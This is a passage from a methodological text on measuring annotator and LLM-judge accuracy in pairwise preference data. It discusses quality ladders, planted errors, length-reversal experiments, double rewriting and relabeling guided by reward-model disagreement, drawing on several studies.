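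A shared preference for length could also have produced the pooled result. The higher-level response was longer in 99.3% of pairs, so lawyers who always chose the longer response would have recovered the order almost perfectly. Pooling helps little, however, when individual judgments barely favor the right order. The lawyers scored other responses against checklists written by legal experts, and these scores put the higher level ahead in only 54.2% of comparisons, counting ties as half. Averaging the scores for each task gave a correlation of 0.150. More scoring might not help, since the averages would converge on what the checklist measures, which may differ from what the prompt varied.

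The pooled result is the relevant one for ranking three chatbots, but a study of annotator accuracy needs the individual judgments. A developer who collects one label per pair gets one person's errors.

### Choosing how hard the ladder should be

Before recruiting the lawyers, *JudgmentBench* tried several ways of producing differences in quality, including models of different sizes and different amounts of computation before answering. A lawyer with more than 30 years of experience reviewed the results and found the differences produced by prompting realistic for the work of junior lawyers. GPT-5.4 then judged pairs of responses from neighboring levels. It preferred the excellent response to the good one in 69 of 100 pairs, and the good response to the intermediate one in 67 of 100.

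Some of the other ladders reached up to 90% on the same kind of check. The researchers rejected them because they feared a ceiling effect, in which both of the methods they were comparing for collecting judgments might have scored close to 100% on very easy pairs, hiding any difference between them. An accuracy curve has the same problem. If one annotator is right on 98% of pairs and another on 99%, their expected error counts over 300 pairs each are six and three, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide.

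The check with GPT-5.4 was only a rough guide to difficulty. When LLM judges later saw the same comparisons as the lawyers, GPT-5.4 chose the higher level just 59.9% of the time, even though a third of those pairs were two steps apart. The later prompt was different and did not allow ties. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini chose the higher level 70.2% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so 89.0% of the time. A researcher who had used Claude Opus 4.8 for the initial check might have rejected this ladder as too easy. The lawyers' 66.9% happens to be close to GPT-5.4's first results, but because the LLM judges differ so much, a small pilot with people would be a safer way to set the difficulty.

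### Steps made from model size

Ladders built from model size are older, and they show what can go wrong when a researcher assumes the order of quality. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) used the four sizes of OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3, which were, from smallest to largest, Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci. Ninety crowdworkers read stories by each model and by human writers in response to five prompts. They rated the stories from 1 to 5 and estimated the chance that one system was a better writer than another.

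Ethayarajh and Jurafsky expected people to prefer each model to the next smaller one. Based on earlier research, they also expected people to prefer the human writers to Ada and to see no difference between the human writers and Davinci.

| Comparison | Average estimated chance that the first writes better | Difference in average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Babbage against Ada | 69% | 0.64 |
| Curie against Babbage | 63% | 0.32 (not significant) |
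| Davinci against Curie | 57.5% | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Human against Ada | 58% | 0.82 |
| Human against Davinci | 54% (not significant) | −0.39 |

The estimated chances matched all five expectations, while the ratings matched only two. The ratings also put the human writers significantly below Davinci. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky conclude that average ratings distort people's preferences.

That conclusion may be too strong for the three steps between models, where average ratings did rise with size. The two upper steps were too small to reach significance. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky reply that their tests had almost perfect power, meaning they were nearly certain to detect differences of the size observed. This is hard to reconcile with the results, because such tests would almost certainly have found those differences significant.

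Their case also depends on the expected order being correct. If the two upper steps made little difference to short stories, a rating that showed no clear difference would have been accurate. The estimated chances fell from 69% to 57.5% towards the top, which suggests that the steps shrank, though these figures measure how sure people felt about each system after reading five of its stories. Nobody chose between two individual stories, so the experiment can't show how accuracy on single pairs varies along the ladder.

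### Removing requirements one at a time

*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) built a ladder from checklists and tested it on LLM judges. The ladder covered ten synthetic tasks with five requirements each. Every task had six levels, from a response that met none of the requirements to one that met all five, and each level kept everything from the level below. The judges saw each pair in both orders and could call a tie.

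The experiment also had two kinds of pairs with no quality gap. Some contained two identical texts, which are null pairs in the strict sense. In the others, the responses met the same requirements in different words. The three LLM judges called a tie in all 40 comparisons of identical, nonblank texts, but the results for the reworded pairs were very different.

| LLM judge | Named a winner on reworded pairs | Accuracy at a gap of 1 | Accuracy at a gap of 5 |
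|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 61% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 26% | 94% | 100% |

A researcher who had used only identical texts would have concluded that none of these judges reports false preferences. Llama-3.1-8B reported one for every reworded pair, and in 58 of the 60 it chose the same position in both orders. Qwen2.5-14B chose the same position in both orders in 32 pairs and the same response in 27. Those 27 choices count as false preferences only if the checklist covers everything that matters. If one version was easier to read, preferring it might be reasonable.

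Usami and colleagues then gave Qwen2.5-32B a stricter prompt. The model no longer named winners on the reworded pairs, but its accuracy at a gap of one requirement fell from 94% to 50%. The missing correct answers became ties, which suggests a higher tie criterion. Rao and Kupper's formula fits this explanation quite well. With sensitivity fixed at about 4.7 per requirement, raising the tie criterion from 1.9 to 4.7 reproduces the drop in accuracy and cuts the predicted rate of false preferences from 26% to about 2%. Usami and colleagues warn that they did not randomize the two prompts and that the data are too sparse to show that sensitivity stayed the same.

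The ladder was also too coarse for some of these judges. With the original prompt, both Qwen models scored above 75% at the smallest gap, so their thresholds lay below one requirement. Finding those thresholds would take smaller steps, such as weakening the deadline in the letter to the landlord from "by Friday" to "soon" before removing it. Steps of one requirement might be small enough for people, who could overlook a missing requirement in a long response, but these data come only from LLM judges.

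### Corrupting text by a set amount

A program can damage thousands of texts at almost no cost. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) took ten reference answers in each of four languages (English, Hindi, Arabic and Swahili) and used a program to damage each answer in five ways: cutting sentences from the end, shuffling sentences, changing numbers, deleting names, and padding the answer with repeated sentences. The program applied each type of damage at two severity settings, 0.3 and 0.6. An LLM judge, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B, compared every damaged answer with its original in both orders. When it named a winner, it chose the original 66% of the time in Swahili and 77% to 84% in the other languages.

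KC calls the gold labels "valid by construction", provided that the damage strictly lowers quality, and says that the five kinds of damage guarantee this. The descriptions of the program do not fully support that guarantee. An answer without numbers has none to change, so the "damaged" version is identical to the original and neither is better. The program recognizes names partly by their capital letters, which the Hindi and Arabic scripts do not have, so it may leave many names in place in those languages. If it moves each sentence with probability 0.3, a three-sentence answer has a 34% chance of staying unchanged. Even a real change may not lower quality, since cutting the end off a rambling answer can improve it.

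Unchanged pairs lower the measured accuracy, as do planted errors that don't affect quality. They can also make a judge seem inconsistent if it always guesses the response in the same position, because reversing the order changes which copy it chooses. So part of the difference between languages could come from how often the program fails to change the text.

The two severity settings, 0.3 and 0.6, add the same amount of padding. The program adds *s* × (0.5 + *s*) repeated sentences, rounded up, where *s* is the severity. This gives 0.24 at 0.3 and 0.66 at 0.6, and both round up to one sentence. KC also reports the results for both severities together, so it is unclear whether the judge found any kind of damage easier to see at 0.6 than at 0.3.

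Most of this is easy to fix. The program can compare each damaged text with its original and set aside any that are identical, which would make useful null pairs. A speaker of the language can then read a sample of the rest to check whether they are worse.

### Auditing a ladder without removing the hard steps

Checks like these are part of auditing a ladder before using it. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026), a study of whether language models have consistent values, contains one of the most thorough audits. Its ladders consist of statements about outcomes in the world, not responses to a prompt. For each ladder, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three less desirable and three more desirable versions of an existing statement, for a total of seven levels. People then reviewed the ladders and marked 35 for revision.

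The audit covered 146 ladders of seven levels each. An LLM judge, GPT-5.5, compared every pair of levels in both orders, making 42 comparisons per ladder. Ajayi and colleagues dropped any ladder on which GPT-5.5's accuracy was below 95%, meaning three or more wrong answers. They also had GPT-5.5 look for faults in each step and rank all the levels, and they dropped any ladder that it did not rank exactly as intended. After all three tests, 100 ladders remained.

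Ajayi and colleagues then compared each level with 30 unrelated statements to test whether models chose the ladder's statement at least as often when it became more desirable. On average, this held across all levels in only 59.5% of cases. Strict filtering suited this test because a critic could have blamed the ladders for the failures if the order of the levels had been doubtful.

The same filter would ruin an experiment on accuracy because it leaves nearly all the scores at the ceiling. On the 100 ladders that passed, the tested models picked the better of two levels in 90.8% to 99.4% of comparisons, with an average of 97.3%. Even Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, scored 95.9%, three points below GPT-5.4 with reasoning off.

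A simple calculation shows why. Suppose GPT-5.5 is always right when two levels are at least two steps apart, so it can make mistakes only on the 12 comparisons of neighboring levels. Assuming these mistakes are independent, the table gives the chance that it makes at most two and the ladder passes the 95% rule.

| Accuracy on neighboring levels | Chance that the ladder passes |
|---|---|
| 95% | 98% |
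| 75% | 39% |
| 60% | 8% |

The filter keeps almost every ladder with obvious steps but removes most ladders with steps near the 75% threshold, where data are needed to fit an accuracy curve. A ladder with steps as hard as those in *JudgmentBench*, which GPT-5.4 judged correctly 67% to 69% of the time, would pass about one time in five.

Filtering can also hide a bias that the LLM judge shares with the annotators. The hypothetical annotator from earlier was 85.8% accurate on one-step pairs when the better response was longer and 59.3% accurate when it was shorter, or 72.5% overall. Suppose the LLM judge also likes long responses, so the filter keeps 80% of the pairs where the better response is longer and only 40% of the others. The annotator would then appear more accurate, at 77% on the remaining pairs, because the filter removed many of the pairs that mislead her.

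A better audit tests whether the levels are in the right order without requiring every comparison to be easy. In *JudgmentBench*, GPT-5.4 correctly ranked good responses above intermediate ones in 67 of 100 comparisons. This is enough to support the order, because a judge with no preference between the levels would do that well less than once in a thousand attempts. GPT-5.4 could detect a difference between the levels, but the difference was small enough to cause many mistakes.

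People can also check that the two responses in a pair differ as the researcher intended, without saying which they prefer. For the letter to the landlord, they would confirm that only one version contains a deadline. A pair that passes this check should stay in the experiment even if an LLM judge gets it wrong. But if the judge prefers the lower level in well over half of its comparisons, the intended order may be wrong, and an expert should read those responses before anyone uses them.

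## Re-annotation by length and style difference

Re-annotation uses pairs that people have already labeled, whereas planted errors and quality ladders require new responses. The researcher can choose pairs that vary in quality gap and length, collect more careful labels for them, and see where the old labels are wrong.

### Building the grid

She first sorts the pairs into a grid by quality gap and length difference. She could measure the gap as the difference between expert ratings of the two responses, and use the same ratings to judge provisionally which response is better. The table shows an invented but plausible share of a dataset in each cell, where "longer" means at least 20% longer.

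| Quality gap | Worse response longer | Similar length | Better response longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| Medium | 4% | 8% | 18% |
| Large | 1% | 4% | 20% |

A random sample of 900 pairs would include only about nine with a large quality gap in which the worse response is longer. Drawing 100 pairs from every cell instead gives each accuracy figure a margin of error of at most 10 points. Other experts then compare the responses in each sampled pair, with time to check facts and without seeing the old label. Their verdict becomes the gold label, and a pair changes column if they overturn the provisional label.

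The left-hand column matters most because it is the only one where reading carefully and picking the longer response lead to different answers. An annotator who always picked the longer response, and guessed when lengths were similar, would be right on about 72% of this dataset. She would score zero in the left-hand column but 100% in the right-hand column, where she would look better than a careful reader who is right 90% of the time.

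Re-annotation can hide this bias if the experts share it. Suppose the old labels are right on 59 of 100 pairs where the worse response is longer, and the experts, who also like long answers, repeat 20 of the 41 mistakes. In those 20 pairs, the longer response now seems better, so they move to the right-hand column and count as correct. The old labels match the experts on 59 of the remaining 80 pairs, so measured accuracy rises from 59% to 74%. The experts could reduce this risk by listing the errors in each response before they choose.

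Three columns may also be too few. Hosking and colleagues plotted crowdworkers' quality ratings against length and found that ratings rose with length until repetition became a problem, then fell. A grid that puts every longer response in one column would average the rise and the fall together.

### What the grid cannot separate

Even a well-filled grid compares pairs that differ in more than length. Suppose two pairs of letters to the landlord about the boiler both have a medium quality gap. In one pair, the worse letter is short because it omits the repair deadline. In the other, the worse letter is long and gives the wrong date for the breakdown. If annotators notice the missing deadline 70% of the time and the wrong date 20% of the time, and otherwise guess, their accuracy is 85% on the first pair and 60% on the second. The grid would show a 25-point difference between columns even though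 length didn't influence any annotator.

Sorting the pairs more finely helps control only for features the researcher has recorded. A longer response nearly always has more content, such as another example, a caveat or a claim that might be false. To measure the effect of length alone, she has to change the length of a response and see whether people's choices change.

### Reversing the length order in legal work

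*JudgmentBench*, the experiment with lawyers on a three-level ladder, shows why this is necessary. The higher-level response was longer in 99.3% of pairs, so only about 11 of the 1,530 comparisons belong in the left-hand column. Excellent responses were typically about 1.4 times as long as good ones and twice as long as intermediate ones.

In these data, the size of the length gap made little difference to how often the lawyers chose the higher level. When the researchers divided the comparisons into quarters by difference in word count, the lawyers chose the higher level 64.0%, 67.1%, 70.7% and 65.7% of the time, from the smallest difference to the largest. Each figure has a margin of error of about 5 points, and a test found no significant trend. Length may not affect lawyers' choices, or they may respond to which output is longer and hardly notice by how much.

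A statistical model predicted the lawyers' choices from word count, sentence length, reading difficulty, and the number of headings and list items. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.67, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The rule "pick the longer output" would score about the same, because the lawyers chose the longer output about two-thirds of the time. That rule also picks the higher level almost every time, so the model's score doesn't show whether the lawyers were responding to length or to quality.

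The researchers therefore reversed the length order. They kept each excellent output and had the same model write a new version of its lower-level rival, with a target length of

*T* = 2*w*_E − *w*_B,

where *w*_E and *w*_B are the original word counts of the excellent output and its rival. If the excellent output had 1,400 words and the rival 1,000, the new rival would have about 1,800. It would be 400 words longer than the excellent output, where the old one had been 400 words shorter. The researchers accepted the first complete version that was within 5% of the target and longer than the excellent output.

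Twelve lawyers who had judged the original pairs returned to judge the new ones. The table shows how often they chose the excellent output.

| Excellent output against | Judgments | Before | After | Drop in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% | 31.7 (14.6 to 46.9) |
| Good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% | 19.2 (4.3 to 33.8) |
| Either | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% | 26.7 (11.3 to 41.1) |

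The lawyers' preference for the excellent output disappeared. It may even have reversed, but 43.7% is close enough to 50% that differences among 12 people could explain the gap.

### Dividing the advantage between length and quality

To estimate how much of the original preference came from length, the researchers used a simple model:

P(before) = 0.5 + *Q* + *L* and P(after) = 0.5 + *Q* − *L*.

*L* is the contribution of length, which helps the excellent output at first and hurts it after the reversal, and *Q* is the contribution of everything else. *L* is half the drop in win rate, or 13.3 points. *Q* is the average of the two win rates minus 50, or 7.0 points. Length therefore accounts for 13.3 of the original 20.3 points above chance, or 66%. With equal lengths, the lawyers would choose the excellent output 57.0% of the time.

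Adding percentage points is crude because win rates cannot go above 100%. Adding the contributions inside the logistic curve F avoids this problem. The value inside F is the log odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is 0.86 before the reversal and −0.25 after it. Length contributes half the difference between these values, 0.56, and everything else contributes their average, 0.30. Length's share is then 65%, and the win rate at equal lengths is 57.5%. The two methods agree closely because neither win rate is far from 50%.

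The logistic version also allows a rough check on whether the ladder's steps are equal. The part not due to length is 0.19 for outputs one level apart and 0.39 for outputs two levels apart, which is consistent with equal steps. The length part also rises, from 0.39 to 0.68, which suggests that the size of the length difference matters after all. But the intervals in the table are too wide for either pattern to be strong evidence.

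Both calculations assume that length helps the excellent output before the reversal as much as it hurts it afterwards. If length instead hurts twice as much as it helps, perhaps because the new rivals look unusually thorough, the 26.7-point drop divides into 8.9 points before the reversal and 17.8 after, and length explains only 44% of the original advantage. If length helps twice as much as it hurts, it explains 87%, and the two win rates are not enough to tell which assumption is right.

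They also assume that the new rivals are as good as the old ones apart from their length, which is doubtful. An intermediate output that started at half the length of the excellent one had to become about three times as long. The model may have added useful analysis, in which case some of the drop reflects better work. If that improvement took 5 points from the excellent output, length's share of the drop falls to 53%. If the model instead added padding that took 5 points from the rivals, the share rises to 78%. A useful control would be to regenerate some rivals at their original length and have experts check whether the long versions still belong at the same place on the ladder.

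The 12 lawyers made 25 judgments each on average. The researchers calculated their intervals by resampling the lawyers, which puts length's share between about 44% and 94%. The interval for the overall drop is roughly twice as wide as 300 independent judgments would give, so the lawyers probably differed in how much length swayed them. The true uncertainty may be even larger, because the calculation doesn't account for the tendency of judgments on the same task to agree.

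Length probably contributed to the lawyers' choices, since even the low end of the interval for *L* is 5.7 points. It may not have misled them, though, because the longer memos may also have been more useful.

### Confident answers and unnoticed errors

Researchers can also change the tone of a response by instructing the model. In 2023, Hosking and colleagues told five language models, all since replaced, to answer with authority or with caution, and in simple or complex language. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in the responses, and the researchers checked a subset themselves. The table gives the share of responses, excluding refusals, in which the crowdworkers and the researchers each found a factual error.

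| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers | Crowdworkers' rate as a share of researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

The last column is roughly the share of errors the crowdworkers caught, if every error they marked was real. Any false alarms would make the true share lower. By the formula for planted errors, ½ + *v*/2, an annotator who notices 57% of errors and otherwise guesses would be right on 78% of pairs with one faulty response, while one who notices 9% would be right on 54%. The second annotator's accuracy could fall further if the confident tone also made her prefer the faulty response.

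The researchers' figures rest on few cases. The percentages are consistent with 6 faulty responses out of 48 for the cautious instruction and 14 out of 57 for the assertive one, so the true error rates may not differ. The crowdworkers' figures cover many more responses and are more informative. The crowdworkers reported about a third as many errors in assertive responses as in cautious ones, although the assertive responses appear to have been no more accurate.

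Complex language had little effect on how many factual errors the crowdworkers reported. Complexity was also hard to vary independently of assertiveness, because people rated simple responses as less assertive.

As with the regenerated legal outputs, an instruction about tone changes content. The models refused 24% of requests when told to be cautious, compared with 3.5% when given no instruction. Their cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. So part of the difference in what crowdworkers caught may come from the kinds of errors the models made.

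### Rewriting a response twice

A researcher has more control over content if she has a model rewrite an existing response instead of writing a new one. For example, she could ask a language model to lengthen a short letter to a landlord without changing anything else. But the model will probably also correct the spelling and tidy the layout. If people then prefer the longer letter, they may only be responding to the better spelling.

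*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) proposes having the model rewrite the letter a second time, back to its original length. The second rewrite is as short as the original but keeps the first rewrite's corrected spelling. Comparing the two rewrites, rather than comparing the first rewrite with the original, removes the effect of the corrections.

The method was developed to find out what reward models respond to. In one test, a model reversed the sentiment of responses and then reversed it again. If the rewriting had changed only sentiment, a reward model's scores should have returned to their original distribution. The scores did not return to it, so the rewriting had changed something else that affected them.

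Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right average effect under two assumptions. The side effects of rewriting must follow the same distribution in both directions, and they must add the same amount to the score whether or not the response has the feature under study. The first assumption probably holds for spelling corrections. It is harder to satisfy when the rewrite changes length, because the model may invent a detail when it lengthens a letter and drop the deadline when it shortens one.

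A human annotator's choice depends on the difference between two impressions, so side effects that are identical in both rewrites cancel inside F. Side effects that vary at random don't cancel within a single pair, so they act like noise in the quality gap and pull the measured preference towards 50%.

### People and models on rewritten pairs

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) used double rewriting to make pairs that differ in length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user or vagueness. In the jargon example, a plain remark that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure becomes one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Human annotators judged 100 pairs for each feature, with three judgments per pair. The paper compared the majority choice for each pair with the choices of four reward models and three LLM judges.

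The models favored these features much more than people did. The correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models. People chose the flattering response about half the time, while the LLM judges chose it in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs. Lists were the exception. The reward models strongly favored them but disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs, which suggests that people usually preferred the list too.

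In a sample of 2,500 natural pairs from the reward models' training data, annotators chose the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one response had it. On the rewritten pairs, though, people favored jargon much less than the reward models did. This may be because technical terms in natural data often appear in responses that show more knowledge of the subject, in which case the 54.4% would partly reflect a preference for that knowledge. A grid would also mix the effects of jargon and knowledge unless the quality gap captured the difference in knowledge.

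These results do not show how often people make mistakes, because the pairs have no independent gold label. Rewriting can also lower quality. A vague answer about exercise is less useful than one that explains how exercise lowers the risk of diabetes, so people who reject the vague answer may be judging quality correctly. Taking the majority of three judgments hides some individual errors. With 100 pairs per feature, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of 10 percentage points.

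A researcher could measure accuracy by combining the rewrites with planted errors. She would write the bean recipe in plain language and in jargon, each with and without the boiling step, and use four kinds of pairs.

| Sound recipe | Faulty recipe | Accuracy on these pairs shows |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | How well annotators spot the error in plain language |
| Jargon | Jargon | Whether jargon makes the error harder to spot |
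| Plain | Jargon | Whether jargon draws them to the faulty recipe |
| Jargon | Plain | Whether jargon draws them to the sound recipe |

Suppose accuracy is 75% when both recipes are plain and 60% when both use jargon. The jargon must be making the error harder to see, which lowers *b* in the accuracy curve, because it can't favor the faulty recipe when both recipes have it. If accuracy is 75% in both cases but differs between the last two rows, the jargon itself biases annotators' choices, which is the effect *g*. An annotator with low sensitivity needs help checking facts, while an annotator with a bias may only need a warning.

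### Louder copies of the same speech clip

Even double rewriting changes the words. Sound allows a cleaner test because a researcher can make a recording louder without changing anything else. Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) did this in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, a study of LLM judges that rate speech. They also had 15 people judge 60 of the pairs for naturalness and speech quality, collecting 449 judgments in total.

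With ties counted as half, the listeners preferred a copy that was 6 decibels louder 61.2% of the time (95% interval 54.8% to 67.1%). The five LLM judges that compared pairs averaged 57.8%, so people were at least as susceptible. The two clips differ only in loudness, so the quality gap is zero and the preference measures the surface pull. Setting F(*g* × *z*) = 0.612 gives a pull of 0.46. For an annotator with a sensitivity of 1.2 and no lapses, that would cut accuracy at a gap of one step from 77% to 68% when the worse clip was louder.

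Huo and colleagues regard loudness as irrelevant to speech quality, which is reasonable for comparing speech programs. But some listeners may have chosen the louder copies because they were easier to hear. The quieter copies were 7 decibels below the level the researchers used for another set of recordings in the same study.

The study also separated duration from content, mostly using LLM judges alone. It used text-to-speech programs to generate clips of a simple sentence and a fuller one with the same meaning, then lengthened the simple clip by adding silence or repeating it. The table gives averages for the five LLM judges.

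| Comparison | LLM judges' preference for the first |
|---|---|
| Simple sentence with added silence against simple sentence | 41% |
| Simple sentence repeated against simple sentence | 46% |
| Fuller sentence against simple sentence | 71% |
| Fuller sentence against simple sentence padded to the same duration | 70% |

The LLM judges favored fuller wording rather than length itself, since they tended to reject clips lengthened with silence or repetition. The listeners preferred the fuller sentence only 54.7% of the time, which is compatible with no preference. They did not judge the versions with added silence or repetition, so the study does not show whether people also dislike silence.

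A study of written responses could use the same controls. For each longer version of a letter, the researcher would include another padded to the same length with repetition. If annotators prefer the longer version but not the repetitive one, they are responding to the content or style of the extra text, not to length alone.

### Labels selected because models disagree

Relabeling only the pairs that look wrong is cheaper than carefully re-annotating a whole dataset. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) used eight reward models to find doubtful labels in Anthropic-HH, a public dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. It grouped the pairs by how many models agreed with the original label.

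| Reward models that agreed with the label | Share of the dataset |
|---|---|
| None | 7.1% |
| One to three | 18.7% |
| Four to seven | 37.2% |
| All eight | 37.1% |

They then had three annotators judge 40 pairs from each group. The annotators could say that both responses were good or both were bad, and they explained their choices. The more the models agreed with each other, the more often the annotators supported the original label.

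Some of the labels that all eight models disagreed with were plainly wrong. In one pair, the user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. The original annotator preferred a response that advised asking the dog to one that suggested a large bed and toys.

Yeh and colleagues attribute 64% of the unreliable labels in this group to clear human mistakes. This figure covers only pairs where all eight models and most of the new annotators disagreed with the label, so it is not the error rate of the group or the dataset. The percentages in their breakdown fit 33 such pairs, 21 of them clear mistakes. Those 21 are about half of the 40 pairs sampled from the group, which makes up 7.1% of the dataset. Clear mistakes of this kind would therefore affect just under 4% of the dataset, plus an unknown number of pairs in the other groups.

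Pairs chosen because reward models disagree with their labels generally have a higher error rate than the whole dataset, and the remaining pairs have a lower one. Suppose 100 labels in a dataset of 1,000 are wrong, and the reward models' preferences contradict 70 of the wrong labels and 90 of the 900 right ones. A researcher who inspects these 160 labels will find that 44% are wrong, compared with 10% in the whole dataset. If she assumes that all the other labels are correct, she will underestimate the dataset's error rate as 7%.

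This method also misses errors caused by biases that the reward models share with the annotators, such as a preference for length. Suppose that in 60 of the 100 wrong labels the annotator chose a longer, worse response. If the models also score long responses too highly, they might disagree with only 30 of those labels but with all 40 of the others. Length would then appear to play a part in 30 of the 70 errors found, or 43%, when its true share is 60%. The 30 missed errors all come from the left-hand column of the grid.

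## Whether constructed pairs behave like natural ones

Planted errors, quality ladders and rewrites let a researcher control the pairs, but a developer's annotators work on natural ones. An accuracy curve from constructed pairs helps the developer only if annotators do about as well on natural pairs with the same quality gap. They might not, for several reasons, some of which would make accuracy higher on constructed pairs and others lower.

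### How a constructed pair can differ

A planted-error pair usually contains one flaw. A natural response may contain several, which gives the annotator more chances to notice that something is wrong. If the worse response has *k* flaws and she notices each with probability *v*, independently of the others, she notices at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *v*)^*k*. With *v* = 0.2, that is 20% for one flaw and 49% for three. Substituting these probabilities for *v* in the formula ½ + *v*/2 gives accuracies of 60% and 74%, so pairs with a single flaw should be harder than natural ones.

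That changes if the better response has flaws too, as natural responses often do. Suppose the safe chilli recipe claims that kidney beans get their name from their smell, which 90% of annotators notice, and the unsafe recipe doesn't say to boil the beans, which 20% notice. Those who notice the missing boiling choose the safe recipe. Of the remaining 80%, nine in ten notice only the false claim about the name and choose the unsafe recipe, and the rest notice neither flaw and guess. Accuracy is 24%, compared with 60% when the boiling was the only difference.

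A planted error is also usually a small, local edit. As with the chilli recipes, such an edit is easy to miss in a single text but stands out next to the original, which should make the pair easier to judge.

Pairs from a quality ladder should be easier to judge than natural pairs, because all the qualities tend to move together on a ladder. The prompts in *JudgmentBench* raised or lowered the target for six qualities at once, so a lawyer could have judged the memos by any one of them and still picked the higher level. In a natural pair, the better memo might be stronger on four qualities and weaker on two. An annotator who judged by one quality chosen at random would be right on 67% of such pairs, even if she judged that quality perfectly.

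The editing method can leave traces as well. A program that deletes the last 30% of a letter may cut it off mid-argument, and an annotator who sees many such pairs will learn to look at the endings. Traces like this usually make the pairs easier to judge, but they make them harder if they make the worse response look better, for example when a language model inserts an error and also tidies the prose around it.

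Finally, a constructed pair has an intended winner, while natural pairs often involve a trade-off, such as between a polite but vague letter and a blunt one that names a deadline. Annotators will probably disagree more on pairs with such trade-offs, though some of the disagreement will be a matter of taste.

### Real and synthetic bugs in the same hardware designs

The most tightly controlled comparison uses LLM judges instead of people. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 language models as reviewers of code in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Each model was given a specification and one module (a self-contained piece of a circuit) and classified the module as correct or buggy. The gold labels came from simulating the circuits.

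Most of the real bugs came from language models' failed attempts to write the module. For 42 of the designs, a program also created a synthetic bug by changing a single operation in the correct module. The specification and the correct module were the same in both conditions, so only the bug differed. With 12 models and 42 designs, there were 504 judgments of each kind.

| | Real bugs | Synthetic bugs |
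|---|---|---|
| Buggy modules that the LLM judges accepted | 28 of 504 (5.6%) | 9 of 504 (1.8%) |
| Correct modules that they rejected | 22.0% | 20.6% |

The judges missed about three times as many real bugs as synthetic ones, and 10 of the 12 models missed more real bugs. The false alarm rate barely changed, as expected, because the correct modules were identical. One weak model, Llama 3.3 70B, made nine of the 28 misses on real bugs and four of the nine on synthetic bugs. The result does not depend on it, since without it the miss rates are 4.1% for real bugs and 1.1% for synthetic ones.

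Mahmud reports a statistically significant difference (*p* < 0.001). This *p*-value is probably too low, because the test treats the 504 judgments as independent when they cover only 42 bugs of each kind. Models tend to fail on the same items, so a few unusually hard bugs could account for many of the misses.

Mahmud suggests that a synthetic bug changes one visible symbol, whereas a language model's own bug sits in code that the model wrote to look right. This is plausible, but the type of edit also mattered. In a larger set of 50 synthetic bugs, the judges missed 5.0% of those that swapped the two outcomes of a conditional expression, close to the rate for real bugs, but none of those that swapped one logical operator for another. A researcher may therefore be able to make synthetic bugs about as hard to catch as real ones by choosing the edits carefully, though each figure comes from only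 ten or eleven designs.

In six of the 120 real-bug pairs that Mahmud first assembled, the "buggy" module had no actual bug and failed only because of how the simulator handled timing or starting values. These six pairs produced 59 of the 118 apparent misses, and removing them lowered the judges' apparent miss rate on real bugs from 8.2% to 4.3%. Keeping them would have greatly exaggerated how much harder natural errors are to catch than constructed ones.

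The judges saw one module at a time, so these miss rates are not error rates on pairs. If their impressions of the two modules are independent and follow Thurstone's model, the pooled rates imply that they would pick the correct module in 95% of pairs with a real bug and 98% of pairs with a synthetic one. Showing both versions together should help more with synthetic bugs, because the versions differ only in the changed operation, so the true gap in accuracy may be wider. Mahmud ran a side-by-side test, but only with the real bugs.

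### Blind and low-vision listeners

The comparison with human annotators is less tightly controlled. *AD4EDU* (Psychias and Gao, 2026) studied audio description, which is spoken narration of what a video shows, for people who cannot see it well or at all. Four blind and low-vision raters listened to 400 pairs of descriptions. Both descriptions in a pair covered the same moment in a recorded university lecture, and the raters chose the one that would serve a blind student better or called the two equal.

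For 250 controlled pairs, a language model wrote two descriptions so that one broke a single rule of an accessibility standard and the other complied with it. The other 150 pairs were natural, meaning that language models wrote both descriptions and no one planted a defect. The raters agreed with each other 70.4% of the time on controlled pairs and 52.8% of the time on natural ones. Psychias and Gao describe the lower figure as near chance.

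This fits the prediction that annotators find it harder to agree when there is no intended winner. But the result is about agreement, and accuracy can't be calculated for the natural pairs because they have no gold label. It also rests on four raters whose criteria for a tie differed widely. One called 3% of the controlled pairs equal, and another called 62% equal.

The choice of natural pairs may also have lowered agreement. Psychias and Gao included 50 of the 150 natural pairs because an LLM judge had changed its verdict when they reversed the order of the responses. Such pairs made up only 14.7% of the pool the sample came from. But this probably explains little of the difference. If the raters agreed on half of those 50 pairs, they agreed on about 54% of the other 100. For the other 100 to match the controlled pairs at 70.4%, agreement on the 50 would have to be about 18%, which is far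 below chance.

A more serious alternative explanation is that the natural pairs had smaller quality gaps. Capable language models wrote both descriptions in each natural pair, so many of the pairs may have been very close in quality. Accuracy could then depend on the gap in the same way for natural and controlled pairs. Researchers can correct for this difference if they know the gaps, but this study did not measure them.

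The controlled pairs also show what can go wrong with an intended winner. The table compares the raters' choices with the standard, excluding ties. An LLM judge scored each description on the relevant rule and, by those scores, identified the planted defect in at least 97.6% of the pairs it decided.

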